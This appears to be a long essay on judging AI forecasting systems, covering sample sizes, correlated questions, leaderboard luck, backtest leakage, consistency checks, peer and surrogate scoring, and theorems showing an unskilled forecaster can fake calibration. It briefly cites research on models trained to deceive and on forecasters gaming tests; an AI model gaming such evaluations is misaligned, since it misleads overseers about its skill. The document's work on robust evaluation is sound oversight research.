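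Long-dated markets can also misprice events because they tie up traders' money. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within a year, the platform pays no interest and traders can earn 4% elsewhere. A share that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen is worth 98 cents in a year, or 98/1.04 = 94.2 cents today. Traders therefore have no reason to correct a price of 5.8% for the event. If the hospital took that price as a probability, it would buy back-up stock it doesn't need.

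Atanasov and colleagues found that polls had their biggest advantage early in long questions. Dana and colleagues found the same pattern among their traders. In the first half of a question's life, the weighted beliefs scored 0.116 and the price 0.136 (lower is better). In the second half, the weighted beliefs scored 0.096 and the price 0.093. Prices also did worse when the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was large.

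Tied-up money probably wasn't the main reason in this case. It should make prices badly calibrated, but most of the beliefs' early advantage was in discrimination.

### Markets among disagreeing AIs

Alexander thinks markets will remain useful even when everyone can consult an excellent AI forecaster, because the AIs may disagree. A developer or government could bias a model on purpose, or the training data could introduce bias. Alexander suggests trusting whichever AI wins money from the others, or ignoring the AIs and using the market price. AI would also make forecasting so cheap that hundreds of agents could bet on every question, which might solve thin trading.

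But if forecasts are that cheap, an overseer could ask the same hundreds of agents for their probabilities and weight them by their records. This would avoid the problems with profit seen in Prediction Arena. More agents also add little information if they all run on the same few models, as the best Metaculus bots did in the spring. And a government willing to bias an AI may also be willing to fund its bets.

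Another objection is that a market needs a question that somebody can resolve. In Alexander's own example, two AIs disagree about whether J. D. Vance would be a great president. Traders could bet on growth or unemployment under Vance, but those bets would leave out much of what the AIs disagree about. Schwarz argues in Asterisk that people will prefer to ask a chatbot, partly because it can discuss questions like this. Schwarz sells AI forecasts, but the point is fair.

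The best argument for a market is that nobody has to choose the weights. In a record-weighted poll, someone decides which AIs to include, which past questions count and how fast the weights should change. People who distrust each other's AIs are unlikely to agree on who should make those decisions. In a market, anyone who thinks the price is biased can bet against it, although traders still have to trust whoever rules on the outcome. This advantage matters much more to two governments with rival AIs than to a hospital group, which can choose a formula for itself.

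## How many resolved forecasts separate skill from luck?

A few hundred resolved forecasts are usually enough to detect an edge of 0.02 over a market price, as long as the questions are independent and the overseer chose the forecaster before seeing its scores. Real records often meet neither condition, and smaller edges take many more forecasts to detect.

### The noise in one question

Suppose the forecast is p, the market price is b and the outcome x is 1 or 0. The edge on that question is

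(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² + 2x(p − b)

Only the last term depends on the outcome, so the edge takes one of two values, which are 2|p − b| apart. If the event's true probability is q, the variance of x is q(1 − q), and therefore

variance of the edge = 4(p − b)² q(1 − q)

The expected edge is (b − q)² − (p − q)², as before. If the forecast is exactly right (p = q), this simplifies to (p − b)².

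In the earlier example of 0.80 against a price of 0.60, the edge on each question is either +0.12 or −0.28. If 80% is right, the system gains 0.04 per question on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, four times the average gain. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n, so it takes 16 questions just to bring it down to the size of the average gain.

The usual test credits a forecaster with skill if its measured edge is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. A forecaster with no edge passes 5% of the time. For a skilled forecaster to pass 80% of the time (a "power" of 80%), its true edge has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Solving for n gives

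n = 6.2 × variance / edge²

Suppose a system's forecasts are exactly right, the events are close to even, and its edge is 0.02. Its forecasts must then differ from the price by √0.02, or about 14 percentage points. The variance is 4 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.02, so n is 6.2 × 0.02/0.0004 = 310.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the same formula but get a higher answer, 348, because they assume that forecasts differ from the price by 15 points. With that difference, an edge of only 0.02 implies that the true probability is about 14 points from the price, so the forecasts overshoot slightly.

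### Half the edge, twice or four times the forecasts

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also calculate that detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392 forecasts, four times as many. This is correct if the variance stays the same, but that assumes a weaker forecaster that still moves 15 points away from the price when the truth is only about 11 points away.

A forecaster's edge can also be smaller because it disagrees less with the market. If its forecasts are exactly right but only 10 points from the price, its edge is 0.01 and the variance also halves, to 0.01. It then needs 620 forecasts, only twice as many.

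An overseer can calculate the variance from the record instead of guessing it. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compares the company's system with Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,810 shared questions. The system led by 0.010, with a confidence interval of about ±0.003. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question, less than half of what Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assumed. The superforecasters' interval on 57 ForecastBench questions implies about the same figure. The noise is lower in these records, probably because the compared forecasts are often close together and many of the events are either very likely or very unlikely.

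| Edge | Forecasts needed if always 15 points from the price | If exactly right | With a standard deviation of 0.065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 | 310 | 65 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 620 | 260 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,240 | 1,050 |

The last column is encouraging, but a standard deviation estimated from a few dozen questions can miss rare upsets. Suppose a system says 99% whenever the price is 97%. It gains 0.0008 each time the event happens and loses 0.0392 when it doesn't. If the market is right, there is a 22% chance that 50 such events all happen. All 50 gains would then be identical, and any test based on their standard deviation would make the edge look certain.

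*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AIA Forecaster's developers tested it on 64 live markets and acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish it from the market consensus. Even with the optimistic standard deviation of 0.065, a test of 64 questions cannot reliably detect an edge smaller than 0.02.

Raw Brier scores also vary a lot over so few questions. Metaculus analysed 64 resolved questions about AI on which its community forecast had scored 0.207. In a simulation, even a perfectly calibrated forecast scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time.

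At the other extreme, FutureSearch found a difference of 0.0005 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 over about 1,900 questions (p = 0.85). If the real difference is that small, confirming it would take roughly 300,000 questions, and few overseers would have reason to care which model was better.

### Questions that hardly count

Many questions are nearly settled when the forecaster answers them. If the market price is 97%, a forecaster who correctly says 100% improves on the market's Brier score by only 0.0009. About half of ForecastBench's market questions are roughly this one-sided, so they add very little to anyone's average edge.

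Suppose half the questions are settled, and a system matches the price on those but has an edge of 0.02 on the open ones. Its average edge is 0.01, and it needs about 620 resolved questions to separate skill from luck, of which only the 310 open ones provide any evidence.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring agents only on markets where they meaningfully disagree with the price. This would make the edge look bigger, but it wouldn't shorten the wait in this example. A question on which the system copies the price adds no edge and no noise, so leaving it out doesn't change the test. They also write that bolder disagreements shrink the standard error, but under their own variance formula, the standard error grows. Bold forecasts help when they are right because the edge grows with the square of the gap between forecast and price, while the standard error grows only in proportion to that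 gap.

Skill at forecasting rare events also takes a long time to distinguish from luck. If the hospital's AI system puts the chance at 7%, the purchasing manager puts it at 2% and the system is right, its edge is only 0.0025. Detecting an edge that small takes about 650 deliveries by the formula, or 54 years of monthly ones. Testing the system on 50 drugs at once would reduce this to 13 months if shortages of different drugs were independent. They may not be, because one closed factory or port strike could delay a dozen drugs.

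### Questions that move together

Elections cause the same problem. Suppose an AI system is more optimistic than the market about one party in ten states. The system will probably beat the market in nearly all of them if the party has a good night and lose in nearly all of them if it has a bad one, so the ten results are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Kish's formula, used above for forecasters with correlated errors, also works for questions. If n questions come in groups of m, and the edges within a group have correlation ρ, they are worth

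n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 350 questions in 35 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 350/3.7, or about 95. Under Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions, the power to detect an edge of 0.02 falls from 80% to about 36%. More questions about the same 35 events would help very little, because the effective sample size can't rise above 35/0.3, or 117.

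An overseer who ignores the grouping will also see skill where there is none. The true standard error is 1.9 times the one the overseer calculates, so a forecaster with no edge passes the 5% test about 20% of the time. (What matters is the correlation between edges, not between outcomes. A system that is above the price in five states and below it in the other five has partly hedged its bets.)

Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, measured this effect on leaderboards for models that forecast numerical series. The leaderboard with the most entries, GIFT-Eval, has 97 tests drawn from 28 datasets. Treating each dataset as independent, they calculated that the smallest difference in average rank the leaderboard can reliably detect is 6.8 places. Neighbours in its top ten are typically 0.91 places apart, and the whole top ten spans 11. Distinguishing typical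 neighbours would take about 48 times as many datasets.

The answer depends on what counts as independent. When Sikder and Pillutla treated the 2,554 series on another leaderboard, BOOM, as independent, they could separate all nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten. When they grouped the series into 23 domains, they could separate only five of those pairs.

The usual remedy is to calculate the uncertainty from groups of related questions instead of single questions. *EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark for forecasts of European power markets, repeatedly draws random sets of days and recalculates the ranking for each set. It keeps all of a day's contests together because they share the same weather. An overseer could similarly group questions by election or supplier. Choosing the groups is hard because questions about oil prices, inflation and a war in the Gulf might all depend on one event.

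### The best of many

Even 350 independent forecasts aren't enough if the overseer picks the top forecaster from a leaderboard. Suppose 100 forecasters have no edge. Each one's measured edge, in standard errors, is then roughly a random draw from a normal distribution. A single draw is above 2.5 only 0.6% of the time, but the largest of 100 independent draws averages about 2.5.

With Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's figures, the standard error after 350 forecasts is 0.15/√350 = 0.008. The luckiest of the 100 forecasters would therefore appear to have an edge of 0.02, the same edge the test was designed to find. The effect is smaller if many forecasters use the same model, because they tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

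The same arithmetic explains why the top ten bots in Metaculus' spring tournament were clearly better than the field but hard to tell apart. Their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 2.2 points, on a scale where the average score is about 0. If all 173 bots were equally good, the luckiest would score only about 6, but all ten leaders scored above 13. The gap between first and tenth place was 5.7 points, while ten equally good bots with independent luck would typically have a gap of about 7.

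*Learning to forecast* (2022) reached a similar result by another method for a contest on forecasting a German stock index, temperatures and wind. It resampled the contest's weeks to create many alternative histories. The actual winner came first in 48.5% of them and the runner-up in 31.8%. The paper describes this as reassuring about the ranking, which is fair for the top few places, but the winner lost in just over half of the histories.

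One remedy is a stricter significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of forecasters, so with 100 of them each has to reach p < 0.0005, or 3.29 standard errors. Keeping 80% power then takes about 960 forecasts instead of 350. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Sikder and Pillutla used this method and couldn't separate any two adjacent entries in GIFT-Eval's top ten.

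With hundreds of entries, it may be more sensible to limit the share of false discoveries, as Dominus did for the 527 entries on ForecastBench. Even a perfect forecaster would have failed a Bonferroni test there, because it required a p-value of 0.000095 and the smallest that 2,000 random resamples could produce was 0.0005.

A simpler option is for the overseer to test the winner on new questions, ignoring its old scores. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over, so the ordinary test with about 350 forecasts is valid again. The drawback is another long wait, during which the developer may replace the model.

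The overseer can also shrink each forecaster's measured edge towards the group's average:

estimated edge = group average + k × (measured edge − group average)

where k = (variance of true skill) / (variance of true skill + squared standard error)

The variance of true skill is roughly the variance of the measured edges minus the average squared standard error. Suppose 100 systems have an average edge of −0.01 against the market, and their true edges have a standard deviation of 0.01. After 350 forecasts each, the standard error is 0.008, and k, the share of the variance in measured edges that comes from true skill, is 0.61. The best measured edge will be around 0.022, which is 0.032 above the average, so that system's estimated true edge is −0.01 + 0.61 × 0.032, or a little under 0.01. If the same 0.022 came from only 100 forecasts, k would be 0.31 and the estimated edge would be about zero.

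I think shrinkage is the most useful of these remedies for setting weights, because it estimates each system's skill instead of just labelling it "skilled" or "not proven". It also needs no separate correction for picking the winner, if the assumptions about the group are right. If one system is far better than all the others, shrinkage will underrate it until it has a long record.

### Checking after every question

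The sample-size formula assumes that the overseer chooses n in advance and tests the results once. Most people check whenever new results come in, and ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night. If someone applies an ordinary two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Someone who keeps checking forever will eventually get a significant result, even if the forecaster has no edge.

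Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed tests that remain valid however often people check the results. We bet against the claim that the forecaster has no edge. In the example of 0.80 against 0.60, the break-even probability was 0.70, so we start with $1 and pay 70 cents for each bet that returns $1 if the event happens. A Kelly bettor who believes the probability is 80% would stake a third of their money each time, and we do the same. Our money is multiplied by 8/7 if the event happens and by 2/3 if it doesn't.

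If the true probability is 70% or lower, our money can't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise we could stop at $20 and expect to end up with more than the $1 we started with. This is a case of Ville's inequality. We can therefore check after every question and declare an edge as soon as we have $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm however long the record gets.

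This freedom can require more questions. If 80% is right, the bettor needs roughly 170 questions for an 80% chance of having reached $20, compared with about 100 for the ordinary test. But the bettor can stop on reaching $20, which takes about 120 questions on average.

This simple version tests the claim that the system has no edge on any question. Choe and Ramdas point out that rejecting it shows only that the system was better at some point, which isn't very interesting. Their own tests concern the average edge so far. They also produce a "confidence sequence", a series of intervals updated after each question. There is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average edge up to that point. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance.

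The method doesn't assume that skill stays constant, which is useful for AI systems that change. Its main version requires scores with fixed limits, so it works for the Brier score but not the log score.

Choe and Ramdas tried it on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games, or four seasons. The small gap between the forecasts helps explain why it took so long. In four of the seven games of the 2019 World Series, they differed by less than four percentage points. By the sample-size formula, even the ordinary test needs more than 6,000 games when the gap is three points.

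Related questions are still a problem for sequential tests. The bettor has to see one result before betting on the next, which isn't possible when ten state results arrive on the same night. An overseer should treat them as a single round and bet on their average edge.

### ForecastBench's 50-day wait

ForecastBench starts scoring a system 14 days after the system submits its forecasts and adds it to the tournament leaderboard after 50 days, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. The wait is that long because Bastani and colleagues found that a reliable estimate needs about 50 days of predictions.

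"Reliable" here means the rankings are fairly stable. According to Dominus' summary of the institute's stability analysis, the correlation for market-question rankings levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the systems in the top quarter after 50 days stay there, compared with the 25% that would by luck alone. The wait is therefore long enough to separate good systems from mediocre ones, although about 30% of the apparent leaders drop out of the top quarter.

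Fifty days is much less adequate for showing an edge over the market. If 100 uncorrelated market questions resolve in that time and the standard deviation is 0.065, the smallest edge the test can reliably detect is about 0.016, which is nearly as large as the superforecasters' edge.

The preliminary leaderboard lists a system even sooner, once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days. The Forecasting Research Institute says its stability analysis suggests these early results are robust. But many of the questions concern share prices and economic data over the same few days, so they are weaker evidence of skill than 225 unrelated questions would be. If a system expects shares to rise and the whole market falls that week, it will get dozens of them wrong at once.

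## What can be learned before questions resolve?

A new AI system has no resolved forecasts, and its developer may replace it before it has a few hundred. An overseer who can't wait for forecasts to resolve can instead test the system on past events, check whether its forecasts are consistent with one another, or score them against something other than the outcome.

### Backtests

A backtest scores a model on questions whose outcomes we already know. The tester picks a past date, tries to limit the model to information from before then, and asks what happened next. This can produce thousands of scored forecasts in a day. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that outcomes can reach the model through its training data, its search results and even the choice of questions.

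Most obviously, a model can learn outcomes from its training data. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a stated training cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since a November visit was already in the news in October. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that models kept an advantage on questions from before their cutoff, even when their written reasoning mentioned nothing they shouldn't have known.

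Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured how much such a leak improves a model's score. They trained two copies of an open model on text that included news-style articles about ForecastBench questions. The text was the same for both, except that only the first copy's articles stated the outcomes. A single article about a question improved that copy's Brier score on it by about 0.01, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. The gain from even one article could therefore be mistaken for a real edge over the market.

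Small leaks have large effects on the Brier score because it squares the error. Suppose that without a leak, a model would give 40% to an event that happened, for a score of 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

The usual test for leaks checks whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this test is unreliable. They tried it on five leading models using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff, and no number of backtest scores can distinguish this advantage from leakage without an outside reference.

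One such reference is a model from the same family whose forecasts are known to be clean. ForecastBench has archived the live forecasts of GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its cutoff of December 2025 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), which suggests a leak. GPT-5.5 and three other leading models showed no significant drop when compared with other companies' models. But that comparison could reliably detect only leaks of 0.05 or more, so it can't rule out a leak bigger than any plausible edge.

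### Edited pages and convenient questions

Most backtests also let the model search the web with a date filter, but a page can keep its old date after someone updates it. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a missile database first published in 2017 that had since been updated to list launches up to 2023.

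For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave away the answer. On 93 such questions, a model's Brier score was 0.108 when it read only the pages with major leaks and 0.242 when it read only clean ones. Leaks would affect an ordinary backtest less, because the model would read these pages alongside dozens of clean ones, and some questions would have no such page.

Search services built for AI systems have the same fault. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved what four services returned for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open. They later repeated some of the searches, with date filters on, for 60 questions that had settled. Exa's new results nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with results that another service, Tavily, had returned before the outcome.

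The saved results are also a good way to fix the leaks, because testers can replay them to any model released before the questions opened. When Tao and colleagues did this with four models, their last forecasts scored between 0.217 and 0.244, worse than the market's 0.176. The leaky searches would have made a model that trails the market look far better than the market. But testers can't use saved results to measure how well a system would have chosen its own searches.

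Filters are an easier fix, but they miss some leaks. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, checked the date of every claim in a model's reasoning and excluded claims that were too recent. This cut the leaked share of the reasoning behind its forecasts by 83–89%. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of search results still stated a fact from after the cutoff after filtering. At that rate, if the leaks were spread evenly, a system that reads 50 results per question would see at least one such fact on about half of its questions, though many of those facts would be irrelevant to the question.

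The choice of questions can reveal answers even if no later information has leaked to the model. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 might include this question because its answer is known. But the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A model given the test date can deduce this without forecasting.

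Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published question set and 10% of another had this problem. If a system would normally score 0.20 but the flaw lets it answer 10% of the questions perfectly, its average improves to 0.18, as large a gain as a good forecasting advantage would produce. Testers can avoid this by using only questions for which every possible answer would have been settled by the test date. Questions written from news stories after the event are harder to fix. One example is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

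### Consistency checks

An overseer can also check whether today's forecasts for related questions are consistent with one another. Suppose the hospital's AI system gives a 7% chance of at least one missed anaesthetic delivery in January and a 5% chance of at least one from January to March. These forecasts break the rules of probability, because the longer period includes January and so can't have the lower probability.

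It also permits a sure loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book. If the system's operator will trade at these probabilities, we can sell the operator a share for 7 cents that pays $1 if the January delivery fails, and buy one for 5 cents that pays $1 if any of the three deliveries fails. That puts us 2 cents ahead. If January's delivery fails, both shares pay and cancel out. If only a later one fails, we gain another dollar.

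The same idea applies to forecasts that change over time. A forecaster who says 60% today but expects to say 70% on average after reading tomorrow's news is also incoherent. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that if the gap between the two numbers is D, the largest share of the forecaster's wealth that someone can take for certain is D/(1 + D), here about 9%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models with less coherent forecasts are also less accurate in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They gave models sets of related questions and measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. They then correlated this measure with the models' Brier scores on questions that later resolved, using one set of questions from forecasting platforms and another generated from news articles. A correlation of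 1 would mean that incoherence predicted the Brier score perfectly.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined result is useful, and slightly better than the models' error rates on a general knowledge test (0.55 and 0.38). But the sample of models was small, and the best of ten checks will look good partly by luck. Better models also tend to be more coherent and more accurate, so the correlations are less useful for choosing between two models of similar ability.

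Making a model's forecasts more coherent doesn't reliably make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions on certain checks, the forecasts became more coherent on those checks but did not reliably improve in accuracy or on the other checks. The rules of probability only constrain how forecasts relate to one another. A system that wrongly treats a supplier's factory as closed can still give perfectly coherent probabilities for every month of the year, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks.

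Failing a check is more informative than passing one. The hospital can't tell which of its two forecasts is wrong, but the errors must add up to at least two percentage points, which matters when the threshold for buying back-up stock is 5%. Failures can also depend on how someone asks the question. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that adding irrelevant details to questions about stock returns could make the guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts about ten times larger.

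### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

Forecasters get the best score by telling the truth if they expect the other group to work hard, report honestly and reach the same answer from the same evidence. Without this assumption, everyone could score equally well by agreeing on an answer that takes no work, such as zero. Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private information. If only the hospital's AI system had information from a source inside the supplier, it would score better by leaving this out, because the other group wouldn't know about it. Karger and colleagues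 suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%.

In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people forecast ten short-term quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.52 with reciprocal scoring, −0.53 with scoring against the outcomes and −0.34 with no scoring. This is encouraging, but the reciprocal group was trying to match a panel of superforecasters who were competing for prizes based on the outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if nobody's forecasts were ever compared with reality.

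If both groups consist of copies of one model, their forecasts will match closely whether they are right or wrong. Larger teams won't help, because copies that search the same way will all find an obscure article or all miss it.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other participants' answers, rather than for matching them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a version of this to language models. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the later probability divided by the earlier one. If the second answer raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47.

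If all the participants and experts share the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, each does best by being honest when the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that this still holds approximately when beliefs differ, provided that the pool is large and diverse. In their experiments, training on these scores restored most of the accuracy of a model that had been trained to deceive, even though the expert was about sixty times smaller than the model. The experiments used questions with checkable answers, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

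Copies of the same model aren't a diverse pool. If they all rely on the same false report, a copy can predict the others' answers very well by repeating it, and a copy that corrects the mistake will usually lose points.

### Surrogate scoring

Surrogate scoring uses a stand-in for the outcome and corrects for the stand-in's errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a general formula. If the stand-in is wrong with probability e whatever the outcome, it becomes

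surrogate score = ((1 − e) × score if the stand-in is right − e × score if it is wrong) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a preliminary report is wrong 20% of the time and the forecast is 80%. The ordinary Brier score would be 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. The surrogate score is −0.16 if the report says it happened and 0.84 if the report says it didn't. If the event happened, the surrogate score averages 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04, the same as the ordinary score. But the surrogate score is noisier. For events with close to even odds, its variance is 2.8 times as large, so detecting an edge of 0.02 would take about 860 questions instead of 310.

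The scoring rewards honest forecasts if the error rate is correct and the stand-in's mistakes are unrelated to the forecaster's. The second condition is easy to break. If the AI system reads the same preliminary report before it answers, it gets a better score for repeating the report's mistakes.

Where there is no outside stand-in for the outcome, Liu and Chen use another forecaster's answer and estimate its error rates from how often two or three forecasters agree. This requires many questions and forecasters whose mistakes are independent given the outcome. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a trial of the method on forecasts of whether scientific claims would replicate, but most of the claims had no outcome to check against, so the organisers couldn't tell whether the method had found the best experts.

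The estimate fails badly when some forecasters are copies of one another. Suppose three copies always give the same answer and are right 80% of the time. If the method also has to estimate how often the events happen, it treats perfect agreement as perfect accuracy and calculates an error rate of zero. It then scores every forecaster against the copies' answers, including the 20% that are wrong.

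This problem affects all three methods, and using different models only partly solves it. Spiro found that the errors of models from three developers were highly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that repeated runs of one model vary almost independently around an error common to all of them, so averaging the runs removes the variation but leaves the error. Across 105 pairs of small models making rough numerical estimates, these common errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme values.

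### Adding to a short record

A backtest with saved search results comes closest to a real record. If the questions opened after the model's release and its developer hasn't tuned the system on them, an overseer can give the scores almost as much weight as live ones. I would use other backtests mainly to compare versions of the same system, since those versions probably benefit from similar leaks, and never as proof that the system beats the market.

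Consistency checks are more useful for lowering trust in a forecast than for raising it, but they have the advantage of testing the forecast the overseer is about to use. The hospital can ask this afternoon about both January and the whole quarter, and call the supplier if the answers conflict.

Surrogate scores can extend a track record to questions that resolve slowly, if the stand-in for the outcome comes from outside the group of forecasters and someone has measured its error rate on earlier cases. Reciprocal scoring is most useful for questions that will never resolve, with a panel of people who have good records on other questions. Peer prediction may help expose deceptive answers among varied models, but it is the least suitable of the three for a forecasting record because its scores don't measure how close a probability is to the truth.

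## Can an unskilled forecaster earn a good record?

A forecaster who knows nothing can always become well calibrated in the long run. They can also get a good average score if they choose their own questions, delete their mistakes or open many accounts. But they can't keep up with a well-informed rival on a fixed set of questions when every answer is scored.

### Calibration without knowledge

Repeating the base rate gives good calibration if the forecaster knows the base rate and it stays the same. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be well calibrated without either condition. In their game, an opponent decides each day whether it rains and tries to make the forecaster badly calibrated. The opponent can defeat any fixed forecasting rule by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But a forecaster who randomises can get its stated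 probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the opponent does. This holds even if the opponent knows the forecaster's method, as long as it doesn't know the result of that day's random draw.

Foster and Hart (2022) give a very simple method in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. Suppose all forecasts are multiples of 10%. For each multiple, the forecaster tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days so far on days with that forecast minus the number the forecast implied.

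| Forecast | Times used | Rainy days implied | Actual rainy days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 7 | −1 |

If any forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster uses that one. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0% can't have had too little rain and a forecast of 100% can't have had too much. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their gaps. In this example, it forecasts 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3.

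The aim is to stop the sum of the squared gaps from growing quickly. Using a forecast changes this sum by roughly 2 × gap × (outcome − forecast), so the expected change is

rain: 2 × (1/3 × 2 × 0.7 − 2/3 × 1 × 0.6) = 0.13

no rain: 2 × (−1/3 × 2 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 1 × 0.4) = 0.13

Rain would make the 30% record worse and the 40% record better, and the two effects nearly cancel. The small remainder is the same whether or not it rains, and it shrinks as the forecasts get closer together. By comparison, saying 30% for certain would add 2.8 if it rained. A slightly refined version of the method limits the long-run average calibration error to half the gap between neighbouring forecasts, or half a percentage point for a forecaster who uses whole percentages. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it improves the past record without predicting anything about tomorrow.

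The guarantee takes effect slowly. Under Foster and Vohra's original bound, the average error falls with the cube root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes eight times as many forecasts. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) discusses a recent proof that the error can fall faster, and examines how much faster. These bounds assume the worst possible outcomes for the forecaster. The outcomes of real questions aren't chosen to make the forecaster fail, so faking calibration on them is probably quicker.

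### Sandroni's theorem

Checking more than overall calibration can reveal some flaws in a forecast, but an unskilled forecaster can still pass. Suppose the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately, but it fails to predict the rain that always follows two dry days. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of this research, explain that a randomising forecaster can, in the long run, satisfy every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out.

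Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a much more general result. It covers any test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts, and has a high chance, say 95%, of passing anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. A forecaster who knows the test can use a random method that has at least the same chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

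The proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any dice it planned to roll. The forecaster could then work out the true probabilities, report them and be sure of passing the test. By the minimax theorem, the order of announcement makes no difference in a game like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise. So the forecaster also has a random strategy that passes the test without knowing Nature's strategy.

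### Ways around the theorem

Each way around Sandroni's result drops one of his conditions. Removing the deadline isn't enough by itself, because Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can still pass any test of its successive forecasts, even if the test runs forever. The test also has to include the forecasts the forecaster would have made if earlier events had gone differently. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test of this kind that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. An overseer could try to get these hypothetical forecasts from an AI system by running it on invented histories. But an overseer can't wait forever for a result, and Foster and Vohra note that even a version that fails bad forecasters in finite time may take extremely long to do so.

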